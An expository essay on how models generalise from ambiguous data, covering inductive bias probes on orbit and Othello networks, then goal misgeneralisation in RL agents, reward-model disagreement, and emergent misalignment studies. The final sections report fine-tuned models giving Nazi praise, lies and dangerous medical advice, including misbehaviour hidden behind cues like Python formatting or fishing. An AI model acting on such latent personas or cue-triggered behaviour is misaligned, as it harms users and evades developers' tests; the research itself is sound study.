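Natural training data rarely support two rules exactly equally. When the data favor one rule, the outcome depends on both the strength of that evidence and the learner's preference. In the question task, clear evidence completely overrode the preference. An experiment with tied data measures the preference when no evidence opposes it. Predicting what the same learner will do with natural data also requires knowing how strong the preference is and how often the data contradict each rule. The experiments with 0.1% to 1% of disambiguating examples are closer to natural data than those with an exact tie.

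The features in MSGS may still be too simple to predict how a model will handle natural datasets. The public RoBERTa often preferred linguistic features in MSGS, but Warstadt and colleagues note that similar models still rely on surface shortcuts in natural datasets. They suggest that detecting a verb form is much easier than deciding whether one sentence implies another, which requires combining grammar, word meanings and world knowledge. A model could prefer grammar to title case but still match words instead of working out what two sentences mean.

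Ghosh and colleagues found a similar gap. Fine-tuning and prompting generalised equally well to artificial languages that differed from the training language, but on MNLI, a natural dataset, fine-tuning did better on inputs unlike the training data. They attribute this partly to flaws in natural datasets, such as test sentences that a model may have seen in pretraining. These flaws are a fair reason to prefer artificial languages for a controlled comparison, but developers who fine-tune on natural text still have to deal with them.

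McCoy and colleagues make the same reservation about applying their results to children. Their networks received only typed sentences, while a child also hears intonation, sees what people are talking about, and may occasionally hear a question that shows which auxiliary to move. A learner with such input might learn the main-auxiliary rule without a built-in preference for hierarchy.

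## Fitting a pretrained model to many small tasks to see how it extrapolates

Training on ambiguous data tests which of two rules a model learns for one task. But developers adapt a pretrained model to many tasks, most of which nobody had in mind during pretraining, so it would help to know whether the model groups its inputs the same way for each task. For example, two move orders in a board game can lead to the same board. A network pretrained to predict moves might or might not treat them as equivalent when it learns a new task.

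Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a test for this, which they call an inductive bias probe. They treat the pretrained model as a learning algorithm that receives a small dataset and returns a fitted function. By the no-free-lunch theorems, no such algorithm suits every possible target, so the functions it tends to return reveal its inductive bias. The probe works as follows:

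1. Postulate a world model, which here means a set of states and a map $\phi$ that assigns every input $x$ to a state $\phi(x)$.
2. Draw a small dataset whose labels depend only on the state, so that $y = g(\phi(x))$ for some randomly chosen $g$.
3. Fit the pretrained model to this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Go back to the original pretrained model, draw a new $g$ and repeat, 100 times in the published experiments.
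5. Check whether inputs in the same state received the same predictions, and inputs in different states different ones.

The probe measures whether the model gives all inputs in the same state the same label, not how many labels are correct. If the small dataset has no example from a state, either label for that state would be consistent with the world model.

### Two scores, computed by hand

Write $\hat m_D$ for the function that the model returns after fitting dataset $D$. When the labels are 0 or 1, two scores summarise the results:

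$$\text{R-IB} = P\left(\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j) \mid \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\right),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\left(\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j) \mid \phi(X_i) \ne \phi(X_j)\right).$$

R-IB measures whether the model respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them. The probabilities are averages over pairs of inputs and over datasets.

One of the test problems is a walk along a line. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares it to a frog that jumps between lily pads in a row and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". The input is the list of calls, and the state is the pad on which the frog ends up. Take two pads, with the frog starting on pad 1, and suppose a model has produced these predictions after fitting three small datasets:

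| Labels in the dataset | "stay" (pad 1) | "right, left" (pad 1) | "right" (pad 2) | "stay, right" (pad 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad 1 is 0, pad 2 is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pad 1 is 1, pad 2 is 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both pads are 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has two pairs of inputs that end on the same pad. The predictions match for two of these pairs in the first row, one in the second and two in the third, so R-IB is 5/6, or 0.83. Each row also has four pairs that end on different pads. The predictions differ for four of these pairs in the first row, two in the second and none in the third, so D-IB is 6/12, or 0.5. Without the mistake in the second row, R-IB would have been 1 and D-IB 0.67.

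With randomly drawn labels, two states get the same label half the time, so even a perfect model has a raw D-IB of 0.5 on average. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In their appendix they swap the meanings of 0 and 1, but they also write there that large values indicate a stronger bias towards the state. They give no formula, but $2 \times \text{R-IB} - 1$ and $2 \times \text{D-IB}$ would fit the description.

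On that scale, a model that gives the same answer to everything gets 1 for R-IB and 0 for D-IB, and a model that answers at random gets the reverse. A high score on either measure therefore means little unless the other is high as well.

### When states can be more or less alike

Two planets' positions and speeds are hardly ever exactly equal, so "same state" is too strict a condition for physics. The general version of the probe replaces it with a measure of how well the prediction for one input can be used to work out the prediction for another:

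$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\ell\left(h(\hat m_D(x_i)),\, \hat m_D(x_j)\right)\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss and $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of permitted conversions from one prediction to the other. A value near zero means the two predictions rise and fall together across datasets.

How closely they ought to move together depends on the world model, so Vafa and colleagues build an oracle for comparison. The oracle receives the true state and fits each dataset with the best function from an admissible set $\mathcal{G}$, such as the linear functions. It gives a second measure, $I^*(x_i, x_j)$, for the same pair of inputs. The model's inductive bias towards the world model is then the average of $\hat I$ over all pairs for which $I^*$ lies between two chosen limits, $a$ and $b$:

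$$\text{IB}(a, b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat I \;\middle|\; a \le I^* \le b\right].$$

They sorted pairs of inputs into 20 bins by the distance between the oracle's predictions for the two inputs, then plotted the average distance between the model's predictions in each bin. A model that extrapolates like the oracle would produce a diagonal line.

### A network that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler could use the shapes of planets' orbits to predict where the planets would go. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravitational force, which he could also apply to other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits well has also learned something like Newton's mechanics.

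A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The positions were encoded as sequences of tokens, about 20 billion in all. On held-out orbits, the model's R² was above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that a planet stays where it is.

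For the probe, the state was the relative position, relative velocity and masses. Each of the 100 small datasets had 100 examples, labelled with a linear function of the state. The fine-tuned network's predictions were far from the diagonal, as it gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Force is a more familiar function of the state. Newton's law gives its size as

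$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between planet and sun. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. The team then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the predictions. They did this for five samples of systems, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and another $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$. An oracle that averaged the two most similar labelled states led to the correct law every time.

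Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function. The simulated planets also have at most a thousandth of our sun's mass, so whichever of $m_1$ and $m_2$ is the planet's mass, at least one of the two formulas above barely changes with it. Neither formula contains the distance. It seems more likely that the regression found no simple pattern in the predictions and fitted the noise differently each time. The network would still not have learned Newton's law in that case, but the formulas would not show that it had learned five other laws.

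The comparison with the oracle was also uneven, because the oracle received the masses directly and the network received only positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could hardly infer it, even though the force is proportional to it. To compensate, the team included two labelled points from every test system in the training data. Two of their other experiments are less open to this objection. In one, on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which removes the masses from the problem, and the predictions were still poor. In the other, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The result was again far from the diagonal, and the recovered formula was $m_1/e^r$, which, like the true force, falls with distance.

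A smaller experiment gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without mentioning that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and its results have little bearing on current models.

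### Lily pads and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested five types of network on the frog problem, with two to five pads, and on the board game Othello. Othello players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. The input is the list of moves, and the state is the board. All the pretrained networks followed the rules almost perfectly. Their most probable next move was legal every time with five pads and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

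In randomly chosen Othello games, two move lists that reach the same board are almost always reorderings of each other, so a network could score well just by checking for reorderings. The team therefore ran the probe on every stage of 210 ten-move openings, all reorderings of one another that lead to the same board.

The table gives each network's scores, first when it started the small tasks from random weights and then when it started from pretrained ones.

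| Network | Five pads, R-IB | Five pads, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
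| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

The pretrained networks scored well with two pads, but their scores fell as the number of pads rose, and the transformer did worst. A network that always predicts a legal move may still fail to treat "right, left" and "stay" as equivalent when it learns a new task.

One possible reason is that predicting legal moves does not require the whole state. On five pads, the frog can make the same moves from pads 2, 3 and 4, and two different Othello boards can allow the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. They then computed D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. On Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.458 for pairs with the same moves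 and 0.625 for pairs with different moves, so it confused boards more often when they allowed the same moves. All five networks showed such a gap on both problems.

The gap fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the network tends to give neighbouring pads the same label. Pads that allow the same moves are on average 1.3 places apart, while pads that allow different moves are 2.3 places apart, so such a network would show a gap even if legal moves had no effect on its labels. Comparing only pairs at the same distance, such as pads 2 and 3 with pads 1 and 2, would distinguish the two explanations.

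### The untrained transformer

The transformer's Othello scores raise a problem for the probe because, taken at face value, they imply that pretraining on Othello games weakened its inductive bias toward the board state. Starting from random weights, the transformer scored 0.708 on R-IB and 0.843 on D-IB. After pretraining on 20 million games, its R-IB was about the same, at 0.703, but its D-IB fell to 0.624.

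Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three natural questions about the board, where the two transformers came out in the opposite order.

| Question | Transformer from random weights | Pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

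So pretraining had taught the transformer something useful about the board that the probe's scores do not register.

The random labels may be part of the reason. In the Othello version of the probe, each board gets a random binary label, so two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to get different labels as two unrelated boards. Natural questions tend to have the same answer on similar boards. For example, if black has more discs on one board, it probably still does after one disc changes colour. A network that has learned to treat similar boards alike should quickly learn to answer such questions, but it will tend to give similar boards the same label in the probe, which lowers its D-IB. The general version of the probe can avoid this by allowing only smooth functions of the state, but the Othello experiment allowed any function.

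The untrained network's high R-IB might also come from a weak sensitivity to move order. A transformer gets the order of its inputs only from a position signal, and with random weights it may treat two openings with the same moves in different orders as nearly identical. Such openings often lead to the same board, so the network could respect many of the states without having learned anything about the game.

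Vafa and colleagues report a strong correlation between the probe and performance on the three questions. They combine the scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), give unsigned correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, and conclude that networks with better scores transfer better. But the correlation for the edge question, calculated from their published figures, is −0.96, so a higher ratio goes with lower accuracy on that question.

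Most of this correlation comes from the untrained RNN. Its R-IB of 0.228 and D-IB of 0.990 are close to those of random guessing, but since 1 − D-IB is only 0.01, its ratio is about 23, while no other network's exceeds 5. It also had the lowest accuracy. Without this network, the correlation is −0.43. R-IB alone predicts accuracy on the edge question better, with a correlation of 0.77, or 0.72 without the untrained RNN. Ten networks is a small sample, but these figures support at most the claim that R-IB predicts transfer.

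### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the planetary network had failed to learn Newton's mechanics. They first examined how it represented space. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The list of numbers that represents each token (its embedding) starts out random, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which bins lie next to each other.

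To see how well it had done so, Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, a standard tool for finding out what information a network's internal numbers contain. It looks for a weighted sum of those numbers that matches a known quantity as closely as possible. For the embedding $E_k$ of the bin at position $x_k$, it finds the weights $t$ that minimise

$$\sum_k \left(E_k \cdot t - x_k\right)^2.$$

An R² of 1 would mean that the probe recovers the positions exactly. For the published planetary network, R² was about 0.86. When the team used the probe to redraw a circular orbit, the result was four fuzzy clouds.

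In a simpler setting, with waves along a line, they measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. With 7,000 bins, adding more data helped less at large $D$.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning the law of gravity, since the force depends on distance, but that seems too strong. The network predicted orbits almost perfectly, so it must have had accurate positions in some form, even if a weighted sum of the embeddings doesn't recover them. Repairing the map was also not enough.

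To fix this, Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried that and found it worked worse than tokens. Liu and colleagues traced the worse results to small errors that build up when a network predicts from its own predictions. They added noise to the past positions during training so the network learned to handle such errors, and plain numbers then gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of data.

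They also varied how many past positions the network could use. For short time steps $\Delta t$, Newton's law amounts to

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \Delta t^2\, \vec a_t,$$

where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration that gravity causes at the current position. Two positions are therefore enough to work out the next. With a longer history, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. The team trained networks with both kinds of input and used linear probes to look for forces and for the parameters of the ellipse.

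| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, the networks became steadily more Keplerian as the context grew. Those with longer contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to an ellipse fit being more robust when it uses many points. A developer who chose a network by its prediction error would therefore pick the Keplerian one.

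The lay summary for the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* attributes the improvement to a few simple assumptions rather than to more data or larger models. In a separate commentary, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu concludes that "world models are not unique". People can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations, and when a network has a single task, several world models may do it equally well. Liu suggests that developers who want the Newtonian model add tasks on which ellipses fail, such as chaotic motion, or restrict parts of the network to attending only to the recent past.

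### What the reply leaves open

Liu and colleagues show that changing a network's architecture affects what researchers can read from it. They did not fine-tune their networks on small tasks, so it remains unknown whether the network with a context of two would extrapolate from Newton's state better than the original.

Their setting was also easier. Every simulation had one planet, one time scale and a sun of the same mass, so the force on a planet (per unit of mass) depended only on its position. The original network had to deal with varying masses and up to ten planets. Some of the high R² for force may also be a by-product of accurate prediction. Rearranging the equation above gives

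$$\vec a_t \approx \frac{\vec r_{t+1} - 2\vec r_t + \vec r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

A network with a context of two receives $\vec r_t$ and $\vec r_{t-1}$ and predicts $\vec r_{t+1}$. If its activations contain all three positions, a weighted sum of them approximates the components of the force, whether or not the network calculated a force to make its prediction. This can't fully explain the probe's results, because the approximation is poor where a planet passes close to the sun, and the probe also recovered the force's magnitude, which the weighted sum does not give.

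Running the inductive bias probe on both new networks might not separate Kepler from Newton either. For a given sun, the planet's position and velocity fix its ellipse, and the ellipse, position and direction of travel together fix its velocity, so the two descriptions agree about which inputs are in the same state. R-IB and D-IB depend only on whether states are equal, not on how a network represents them, which Vafa and colleagues count as an advantage. Here it means that a perfectly Keplerian network and a perfectly Newtonian one could both get the maximum score. The general version of the probe could separate them, but only through the choice of admissible functions, since a simple function of velocity may be a complicated function of the ellipse.

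Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. This shows that suitable data contain enough information for a learner with the right bias to find the law.

### How far the scores depend on the set-up

Anyone who uses the probe has to propose the states to test, and a low score does not show which other states the model might be using. Vafa and colleagues could test legal moves as an alternative only because they had thought of it. They suggest future work on constructing a model's implicit states automatically.

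The user also decides how much to train on each small dataset, and this changes the scores. On Othello with 100 examples, the pretrained transformer's scores were fairly stable between 10 and 500 fine-tuning steps, but the RNN's R-IB fell from 0.759 to 0.550 and its D-IB rose from 0.631 to 0.868. The number of examples had a larger effect. The table shows the results for 100 steps.

| Network | R-IB with 10 examples | R-IB with 500 examples | D-IB with 10 examples | D-IB with 500 examples |
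|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.384 | 0.930 |
| LSTM | 0.750 | 0.483 | 0.374 | 0.832 |
| Transformer | 0.862 | 0.578 | 0.363 | 0.853 |
| Mamba | 0.821 | 0.654 | 0.456 | 0.864 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.848 | 0.644 | 0.453 | 0.886 |

After 10 examples, a network may give nearly the same output for every input, which would explain the high R-IB and low D-IB. With more examples, it starts to distinguish between inputs, including some in the same state. The transformer has the highest R-IB after 10 examples but only the third highest after 500. A claim that one architecture is more biased towards the board than another therefore needs to include the number of examples. It makes sense for a developer to test with about as many examples as the real task will have.

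### Reading the network or its training instead

A linear probe takes much less compute than fitting a model 100 times, but it only shows what can be read from a network's internal numbers, which may include many things the network doesn't use. Vafa and colleagues point out that if a linear probe can read several ways of dividing inputs into states, it cannot show which of them the model relies on. The result can also depend on how the researcher writes down the state. Earlier work on Othello found that probes gave different results depending on whether discs were labelled as black or white, or as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

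Both problems matter for predicting what fine-tuning will do. Lovering and colleagues warn that an easily extracted feature can hide a harder one during fine-tuning, even if a probe can find both. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) notes that the usual definition of probing can lead to paradoxical results, and proposes that probing measure the representations' inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues' test measures the fine-tuned behaviour directly. It could distinguish two models that compute the same function but respond differently to further training, which no test of their current answers can do.

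Another approach looks for the bias in the training process. Developers sometimes add a penalty to the loss, called a regulariser, to discourage certain solutions, such as those with large weights. Other choices, such as stopping training early, can have the same effect without an explicit penalty. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to recover the penalty that would have produced a given trained network.

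It assumes that the final weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the sum of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ and an unknown penalty $\mathcal{R}$. At a minimum of the sum, the slopes of the two must cancel:

$$\nabla \mathcal{R}(\hat\theta) = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta).$$

We can calculate the right-hand side from the training data. Suppose there is one weight, the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta - 2)^2$, and training stops early at $\theta = 1.5$. The right-hand side is 0.5. If the penalty has the form $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$, its slope at $\theta = 1.5$ is $1.5\lambda$, and setting this equal to 0.5 gives $\lambda = 1/3$. Minimising the loss plus this penalty gives $\theta = 1.5$ again.

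A penalty of $0.5\,|\theta|$ would have worked just as well, so the researcher has to propose a family of penalties, much as a user of the inductive bias probe has to propose states. With many weights, the researcher can tell from the equations if a family fits badly. Rudoler and colleagues measure the fit by the share of the squared gradient that the penalty accounts for. They caution that a poor fit may come from the wrong family, noisy gradients or incomplete optimisation, and that a good fit does not prove that the penalty would reproduce the original network. Checking this requires retraining with the penalty in place of the feature it is meant to imitate.

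The method recovered penalties the team had added themselves and the known effect of early stopping in linear regression. The team also used it to estimate the effect of dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training) in deep networks too complicated for a mathematical derivation.

An estimated penalty describes a preference among weights, and finding out which cue that preference favours takes further work. In the linear cow classifier, the method would not even have detected the preference for small weights that led to the background rule. Gradient descent fitted both examples perfectly, so the slope of the loss was zero at the end, and every step before that followed the slope exactly. That left nothing for a penalty to account for, so the estimate would have been zero.

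## Evidence about the goals of trained agents and assistants

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward for its actions and adjusting its weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The rewards can fail to determine which goal the agent learns, just as the labels in an ambiguous training set fail to determine which rule a model learns. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, the agent earns the same reward whichever one it pursues, and it gets the same score on a held-out test with more situations of the same kind.

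### A coin that was always in the same place

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, so going for the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with different seeds behaved the same way.

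The share of levels in which an agent gets the coin can hide this failure, because the coin is often in its path. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent had therefore closed only about 8% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The researchers think even this small gain may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

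Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 levels, greatly reduced the failure. An agent that ignores the coin but runs into it half the time would lose only about 1% of its reward on such a mixture. A developer could easily overlook a difference that small in a held-out score, yet it changed what the agents learned. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere even though the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the level during training.

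Variety helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The wrong goal "go to the wall" fitted the CoinRun levels as well as "go right" did. The agents had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the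 coin, even though they were trained on the same reward.

In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. At test time, the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is wrong unless someone has specified whether the goal is the colour or the shape.

### A wrong goal or a lost ability

Langosco and colleagues call these failures *goal misgeneralisation*, and distinguish them from cases where an agent simply stops being able to play. To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

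$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The left-hand sum runs over rewards $R$ that the agent might be pursuing, and the right-hand sum runs over devices $d$, which are fixed tables of responses to what the agent observes. The weights $\eta$ give the prior plausibility of each candidate. If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the reward-pursuing explanation than under the device explanation, it has misgeneralised its goal.

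On a 20-by-20 grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old position were goal-directed, and about 0.07 for paths that began by wandering at random. These paths came from simple rules rather than trained agents. The calculation is intractable for a game like CoinRun, so the claim that the CoinRun agents had a goal rests on watching them play.

### Reward models with equal scores

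For an assistant, the reward often comes from another trained model. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Under the usual assumption, the probability that people prefer answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$ for a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\left(r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1)\right),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores, or have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest score.

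In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward models with equal held-out accuracy lead to the same answers. They pretrained five language models with different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. With error rates this high, the models could disagree often even on ordinary data.

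When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time, at every size and on both tasks. This alone is weak evidence, because several of the 16 may be about equally good. Stronger evidence is that the picks got significantly lower scores from reward models with a different pretraining seed than from those that shared the picker's pretraining. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write summaries that one reward model scored highly, the reward models' rankings of its summaries differed more and more as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak.

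We should expect this. Training moves an assistant towards whatever its reward model overrates, so the shift depends on which errors that reward model makes.

Averaging several reward models helps with some of these errors. Suppose that model $m$ gives an answer the score $r^* + b + \delta_m$, where $r^*$ is the score it deserves, $b$ is an error that all the models share and $\delta_m$ is the model's own error. The average of $k$ models is

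$$\bar r = r^* + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\delta_m.$$

Averaging five models cuts the variance of the independent errors to a fifth but leaves the shared bias $b$ unchanged. In the experiments, groups of five models with different pretraining seeds worked better than groups whose models differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single models, but neither removed the shared errors. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for quality, and assistants overused formulaic answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimising against a group with a shared bias converges on the behaviour that the biased average favours, however many models the group has.

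### Insecure code and bad behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning can also leave open how widely a model should apply what it learns. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may behave badly on subjects unrelated to code, which is usually called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's answers included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice.

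The training set consisted of 6,000 requests for code, answered with insecure code. It fits both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to act harmfully in general. A held-out set of coding requests can't distinguish the two because both produce insecure code. Betley and colleagues therefore asked questions about other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The gap between these figures is a reason not to treat either as the rate at which such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

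Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models that followed something much closer to the narrow rule. They put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example and left it out during testing. The models still wrote insecure code on held-out coding tasks, but their misbehaviour on other subjects almost disappeared. This shows that a model can fail the coding test without having the broader fault, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning would give a narrow result, because the instruction changed the training data.

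Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. In a simpler test, they fine-tuned models on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the models mostly learned to use capitals and kept answering in English.

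Harmless data can cause emergent misalignment too. Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and found some broad misalignment. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

### Why training arrives at the broad rule

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects made them broadly misaligned. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written example, so they suspected that broad misalignment was easy to learn because the model already had a representation of it.

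To look for one, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million of them. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and added each one to the original GPT-4o's internal activity. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly corresponded to what they call a toxic persona. Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

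Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. Adding a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

This suggests that, as with BERT's shortcuts, fine-tuning uses whatever is easiest to extract from the pretrained model. Strengthening a villainous persona already present in the model may take a smaller change than teaching it to be harmful only about code. Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model support part of this. Before any fine-tuning on bad data, Nadaf identified a few directions in the model's internal activity that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing these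 directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the model without fine-tuning raised the rate to 45.4%. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment does not show that training would find the narrow rule if these directions were unavailable.

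*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct comparison by Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues then tried to get a narrower result by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects. The differences shrank with more test answers, as we would expect from noise. They tried only learning-rate schedules on one dataset, so there may still be a narrow solution that this kind of variation doesn't reach.

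Some of the reported effects may depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

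Wang and colleagues reported that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But their test questions could not rule out that the model behaves well in general and badly when a prompt resembles the training data. To test for this, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then asked the usual questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text.

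| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would have concluded that mixing in good data had solved the problem. Models fine-tuned on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code also passed the plain test but failed when given cues related to code.

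In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After training on these recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a message about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. The model had learned to give harmful recipes when they involved fish, and it applied the same condition to questions that had nothing to do with cooking.

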